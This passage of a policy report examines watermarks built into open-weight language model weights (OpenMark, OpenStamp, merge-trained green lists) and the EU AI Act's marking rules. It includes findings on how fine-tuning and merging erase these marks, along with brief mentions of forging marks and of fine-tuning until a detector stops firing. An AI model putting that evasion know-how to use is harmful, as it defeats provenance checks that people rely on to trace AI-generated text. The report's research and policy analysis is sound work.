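Later studies mostly report a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. They set the detector to wrongly flag, for example, 1% of unmarked texts, then measure the share of watermarked texts it catches. The table lists, in order, the green-list watermark that Gloaguen and colleagues tested, OpenMark from Xue and colleagues, the watermark that Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) describe in *OpenStamp*, and the watermark that Scharff and colleagues trained to survive merging.

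| Watermark | Model | Fine-tuning | Text checked | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, logit form | Llama-2-7B | Web text, full, 500 steps | News | 5% | 35% |
| Green list, logit form | Llama-2-7B | Mathematics, LoRA, 500 steps | News | 5% | 99% |
| OpenMark | Llama-3-8B | Mathematics, full, 300 steps | Web text | 5% | 70% |
| OpenMark | Llama-3-8B | Mathematics, full, 1,500 steps | Web text | 5% | 37% |
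| OpenStamp | Llama-2-7B | Alpaca instructions | News | 1% | 100% |
| OpenStamp | Llama-2-7B | Alpaca instructions | Instruction replies | 1% | 70% |
| Merge-trained green list | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | German instructions | English | 1% | 34% |
| Merge-trained green list | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | German instructions | German | 1% | 17% |

These rates are not directly comparable, because the models, training runs, texts and false-alarm rates all differ. Even similar tests have produced different results. Gloaguen and colleagues measured a detection rate of 75% for a distilled green list after 500 steps of full fine-tuning on mathematics. Xue and colleagues measured at most 48% after 300 steps, using a newer Llama model and the same false-alarm rate.

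Gloaguen and colleagues used the same green-list settings as "Mark Your LLM". Their detector caught 99% of the texts before any changes to the model. Fine-tuning on web text reduced this to 35% in 500 steps, which used at most about 8 million tokens, very little for language-model training. LoRA on web text did less damage, but detection still fell to 52% after 2,500 steps. Storing the weights at 4-bit or 8-bit precision barely affected detection, presumably because such methods are designed to keep the model's output unchanged. Each rate is based on 100 texts, so it could be off by up to ten points. Gloaguen and colleagues used a 5% false-alarm rate, which they consider too high for practical use, because current watermarks are too weak for a stricter one.

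Gloaguen and colleagues also tried to make the watermark more durable. Confining it to weights that tended to change little in further training made no great difference after fine-tuning on web text. Using far more distillation data helped in GPT-2, a small model. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detection rate at 1% false alarms was 48% with standard distillation and 81% with distillation on about 9 billion tokens. It reached 91% when GPT-2 learned the watermark from the start of its training. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on watermarked text keeps the watermark outside the domain a user later fine-tunes it on. Fine-tuning on web text still reduced detection to 57% in that model, and training a large model this way would be expensive.

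### OpenMark: a pattern the model can learn

In ordinary distillation, the student learns the teacher's green lists imperfectly, but the detector still tests for the exact lists. OpenMark, which Xue and colleagues posted in October 2025 and revised in November 2026, replaces the fixed lists with a small neural network. The network takes the ten preceding words as input and assigns every token in the vocabulary a value between −1 and 1, which the teacher scales and adds to the token's logit. Xue and colleagues train this network together with the language model, so the pattern shifts towards one that the model can reproduce. Penalties stop the network from setting every value to zero, which would be the easiest pattern to learn. The detector averages the values of the tokens in a text.

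OpenMark also trains against erasure. If θ stands for the model's weights, the training minimizes

L(θ) + β × [A(θ) − A(θ − αg)]

L measures the gap between the model and the watermarked teacher, and A measures its gap from an opposite teacher, which favours exactly the tokens the watermark disfavours. A rises fastest in the direction g, so a step of size α against g moves the model towards the opposite teacher and weakens the watermark. The bracket measures how much such a step would reduce A. Training keeps this value small, which makes the watermark less sensitive to the kind of change that fine-tuning tends to cause.

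OpenMark detected 70% of texts after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500, while the earlier methods detected at most 48% and 23% in the same test. At a 1% false-alarm rate, OpenMark's detection rates fall to 43% and 17%. Xue and colleagues tested the mathematics-tuned models on general web text, and detection would probably be even lower in mathematical answers. OpenMark's improvement in text quality is clearer. Before fine-tuning, perplexity was 4.2 for OpenMark, 4.9 for the distilled green list and 3.6 for the unmarked model.

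A detector can also attribute a text to the wrong model. To test for this, Xue and colleagues put separate OpenMark watermarks into three models and ran each detector on the other two models' texts. The detectors flagged between 0.4% and 1.3% of these texts, close to the intended false-alarm rate of 1%. But the threshold was set by scoring a sample of human texts, and setting one for a false-alarm rate of one in a million would take millions of them. The green-list formula can give p-values that small without such a sample.

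### OpenStamp: a watermark in the final layer

The last step inside a language model multiplies its internal state h, a list of a few thousand numbers, by a matrix U to produce the logits. Bakshi and colleagues add the watermark to this matrix, without retraining the rest of the model:

logits = (U + GSP)h

P rearranges the internal state so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. S uses the result to choose from a fixed set of green lists, and G boosts the tokens on the chosen list. In practice, S blends several lists. The choice depends more on meaning than on the exact preceding word, so a paraphrase tends to keep the same lists.

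To check a text of T tokens, the developer compares how probable the marked and original models find it:

score = (1/T) × Σ ln(p_marked / p_original)

The sum runs over the tokens in the text, and a high score suggests that the marked model wrote it. The score uses more information than a count of green tokens, but the developer must keep the original version of U private, since anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and recover the watermark. OpenStamp therefore can't protect a model whose original weights are already public. The score also has no calibrated p-value, because its typical value on unmarked text depends on who or what wrote the text. A threshold that works for news articles might flag too many student essays.

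OpenStamp's results after instruction tuning show that testing on one kind of text can be misleading. After Bakshi and colleagues tuned the distilled green list on the same Alpaca data, its detection rate was still 95% on news but only 9% on replies to instructions. OpenStamp's rate on those replies was 70%, which matched an older scheme that adds a fixed bias to each token's logit. That scheme needs an extra component that most open-weight models lack, so a user can spot and delete it. Xu and colleagues don't break down their p-values by kind of text, so the 0.008 they report after full instruction tuning may be optimistic for a chatbot's replies.

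### Training a watermark to survive merging

Merging can dilute a watermark without any further training. Gloaguen and colleagues found that an equal merge with the original, unmarked model cut the green list's detection rate from 99% to 50%. Scharff and colleagues prepare the watermark for this during distillation. At each step they form a temporary merged model,

θ_merged = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀

where θ₀ is the original model, θ is the one in training and α is a random number between 0.1 and 1. They measure how far the merged model is from the watermarked teacher and update θ to reduce the gap. The model thus learns a watermark that still works when only part of it remains.

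This training barely helps against fine-tuning alone. After instruction tuning in German, the detection rate on German text fell from 99% to 17%, compared with 14% for ordinary distillation. The training helps more when users merge fine-tuned models. Scharff and colleagues merged a German and a mathematics version in equal parts using SLERP, a common method.

| Text checked, at 1% false alarms | Ordinary distillation | Merge-trained |
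|---|---|---|
| English | 35% | 47% |
| German | 22% | 70% |
| Mathematics | 8% | 53% |

The merged model has a stronger watermark than either of the fine-tuned models it combines. This may be because both descend from the same watermarked model, so merging halves the changes from each round of fine-tuning but keeps what the two have in common. However, someone tracing a text can't assume that the model behind it was merged, and a model that was fine-tuned in German but not merged still escapes detection in about five out of six German texts.

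## What the results mean for rules on open-weight models

Besides the two uses that Xu and colleagues tested, watermarks can be used to comply with the law. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-made. Providers of systems that were on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, except that small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two.

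The duty applies to AI systems, such as chatbots, but not to the models inside them. A developer who publishes only weights therefore doesn't have to mark anything. Anyone who releases a complete chatbot must mark its output, even if they release it under an open-source licence.

The European Commission still encourages developers to build marking into their models, to help the companies that use them. It also suggests that developers may have a stronger duty if their models pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable general-purpose models. These developers must reduce the risks their models create, and marking at the model level may be one way to do so "where appropriate". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

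### What the Code of Practice requires

Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 June 2026. It requires signatories to mark most files with both signed metadata (information attached to the file) and a hidden watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Signatories must watermark any text longer than 200 tokens, the length at which the drafters consider current techniques to have at least basic reliability. That length is realistic for a generation-time watermark, but often too short for a distilled watermark once the model has been fully fine-tuned.

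The Code only "encourages" model developers to watermark at the model level, and it defines encouraged measures as purely voluntary. Its examples are a watermark added to finished content and one added while the system generates it, and it calls the second "model watermarking". The advice doesn't specifically concern the weights, so a developer could apparently follow it by publishing them with a logits processor that any user can leave out.

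Earlier drafts went further than the final text, which no longer mentions training as a stage for watermarking. The first draft, from December 2025, suggested that open-weight models carry marks encoded in the weights during training, according to the law firm Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). The second draft, which the European Commission (2026) published in March, listed training as one of three stages at which a signatory could embed a watermark, but it already only encouraged marking at the model level.

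The rules against removing marks also became narrower. The March draft required signatories to prohibit users from removing any marks. The final version covers only metadata, so it does not protect marks in plain text. For models and systems under open-source licences, a note in the documentation is enough. A stricter rule would be hard to reconcile with these licences, which give users the right to modify what they download.

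Signatories also may not offer tools whose purpose is to circumvent the marks. This rule would presumably cover a program sold as a watermark remover. It is much less clear whether it would cover a medical chatbot whose developer erased the watermark by training on ordinary text, without knowing the watermark was there.

Finally, signatories must test whether their marks are robust, but the listed tests concern changes to the content. For text, these include swapping words, paraphrasing, and translating into another language and back. The list also includes deliberate attempts to remove or copy a mark, but not fine-tuning, merging or other changes to the weights. A developer could therefore pass every listed test with a watermark that disappears after a few hundred steps of further training.

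### Who is responsible after fine-tuning

If a company downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on legal documents and sells access to it as a legal assistant, it becomes the provider of that system and must mark its output. The European Commission gives a similar example, in which a company modifies another provider's system with new training data and offers the result under its own name. The first provider remains responsible only for the original system.

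The company may rely on a watermark that the model's developer put in the weights, but it must still be able to show that the marking complies. The developer's test results would be weak evidence, because they describe the model before the company fine-tuned it. The company would have to retest the watermark on the legal texts its assistant writes, where fine-tuning is likely to have done the most damage.

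A company that runs its assistant on its own servers can more easily watermark the text as it is generated, which works regardless of what fine-tuning did to the weights. If it wants to comply with the law, it therefore has little need for a watermark in the weights. Such a watermark would matter for text from people who ignore the law or aren't covered by it.

The Act requires professional users to say so when they publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are the main group without this duty. If they also assemble their own software around downloaded weights, it is hard to say which provider should have marked the output.

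### Marking by companies that host their models

Anthropic began marking the output of its Claude models worldwide in August 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*. Text carries an imperceptible watermark, which the company says survives copying, pasting and light editing. Supported image files carry signed metadata about their origin. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so users can't leave the watermark out.

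By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part of the Code for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). Three Chinese developers of prominent open-weight models, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are not on the list. Their absence is not a breach of the Act, since providers who don't sign can show compliance in other ways, though they may face more requests for information, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

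A signature also doesn't show whether a company will mark its open weights. Developers can sign for a model they release on its own, and the Code's commitments then apply to that model "as appropriate". But the list of signatories doesn't show which companies signed for their models and which signed only for their chatbots and other systems. Meta and Mistral, which have both published open-weight models, could be in either group.

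### Three different questions about a text

Tracing misuse can mean finding out whether a text is AI-generated, which model wrote it, or who used the model. Article 50(2) addresses the first. A compliant detector must indicate whether content is AI-generated or manipulated, but naming the system or company in the metadata is optional under the Code.

A watermark in the weights can help with the first two questions only when the detector finds it. A clear match suggests that the marked model, or a model derived from it, produced the text. Finding no match means very little, because the text could come from a person, an unmarked model or a marked model that someone has fine-tuned.

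Even a match is open to dispute, because anyone can run a published model, learn which words it favours, and could use this knowledge to plant the watermark in a text from another source. The Code requires signatories to assess this kind of attack, in which someone copies a mark to misrepresent where content came from. It also lets them restrict detectors for plain text to verified experts, such as fact-checkers and researchers, because the results can mislead. Restricting access also helps protect an open-weight model's watermark, since a user with unlimited access to the detector could keep fine-tuning the model until the watermark no longer showed up.

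The watermark is no help with the third question, since every download carries the same mark. If a false news story about an election matches the watermark of a popular model, the author could be anyone who has a copy. To find that person, investigators would need other evidence, such as the records of the social media account that posted the story.

A company that hosts its model is in a better position to trace misuse, because it may be able to connect a text to a customer's account. Under the Code, signatories may log what their systems generate in order to recognise it later, but this creates no general commitment to log prompts or monitor users.

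In principle, a developer could give each downloader a copy with its own watermark. The developer would have to register every user and prepare a separate version of the weights for each. The scheme would also fail as soon as one person shared their copy, and developers publish weights so that people can share them.

### What licences forbid

Xu and colleagues present both kinds of misuse as breaches of a licence. Their argument about copying is weaker than it may appear, because the clause they cite from the Llama 2 terms protects third parties' rights, not Meta's own rights in the model. Other parts of Meta's terms support them better. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out needs separate permission from Meta, and the Llama 3 licence requires products that use the model to display "Built with Meta Llama 3". An ownership test could expose a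 service that hides its use of Llama 3 to avoid this requirement.

Many other licences leave much less to enforce. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and sell the model as long as copies include the copyright notice. A company that only sells access to R1 hands out no copies, so it probably doesn't have to mention DeepSeek. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from July 2025, has a modified MIT licence that also requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. For models like these, an ownership test can show where a service's model came from, but usually not that anyone broke the licence.

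The same is true of harmful text. Meta's terms prohibit using Llama for disinformation, but DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which doesn't limit how people use a model. Someone who spreads false stories generated with R1 may be breaking the law without breaching that licence.

Credit can matter even when a licence has few conditions. In May 2024, a team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that interprets images, and presented it as their own work. Other developers noticed that its structure and code closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-weight model from the Beijing company ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University.

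The MiniCPM team had trained its model to read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo strips, using scans it had never published. The strongest evidence of copying came when Li Dahai, ModelBest's chief executive, reported that Llama3-V could read the characters too, and made the same mistakes. The two students apologised, and the Llama3-V team withdrew its model.

The bamboo strips worked much like a trigger watermark, although nobody had planted them for that purpose and they gave no p-value. The investigators could compare the two models directly because Llama3-V's weights were public. A planted trigger would be most useful against a paid service that keeps its weights private.

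### Should developers have to mark open weights?

The best argument for a duty to watermark open-weight models is that unmarked ones make watermarks on hosted models less effective. Anyone who wants to pass off AI text as human can switch to a model without a watermark, and the incentive to do so is strongest for people with the most to hide.

This also makes the detectors less informative for everyone else. Suppose people wrote half of a set of 1,000 articles and AI wrote the other half, and a detector catches 90% of marked text and never flags human writing. If 400 of the AI articles come from marked models, the detector misses 40 of them and all 100 unmarked ones. AI wrote 140 of the 640 articles that pass, or 22%. If half of the AI articles come from unmarked models, that share rises to 35%, even though the detector still catches 90% of marked text.

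Requiring watermarks in the weights would solve this problem only if the watermarks lasted, and they mostly don't survive full fine-tuning. People seeking unmarked text could also use an older model, since nobody can recall weights already downloaded, or a model from a developer who ignored the rule. Developers who complied would have to accept some loss of quality.

Even if lawmakers extended Article 50(2) to models, the Act's current wording would probably excuse developers. Providers must meet its standards only as far as technically feasible. The European Commission takes this to mean that they need not use a technique that is still undeveloped or unavailable, and that the "state of the art" doesn't necessarily include research at an experimental stage. Watermarks that survive fine-tuning still look like experimental research, so a developer could reasonably argue that no suitable method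 exists.

On current evidence, the EU seems right to place the duty on whoever offers the system, because that party controls how the text is generated and can use a watermark that works. The case for a duty on open weights would be much stronger if a watermark survived continued pre-training with a low false-alarm rate and little loss of quality.

The voluntary part of the Code could do more in the meantime. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage signatories to develop shared benchmarks for marking, and the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* information page. A benchmark for open-weight models could fine-tune each marked model on general web text and on instructions, then measure how often the mark is detected at a 1% false-alarm rate on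 the kind of text used for fine-tuning. Developers who chose to mark their weights would have to report how long the mark lasts, and regulators could use the results to decide when to require a mark.
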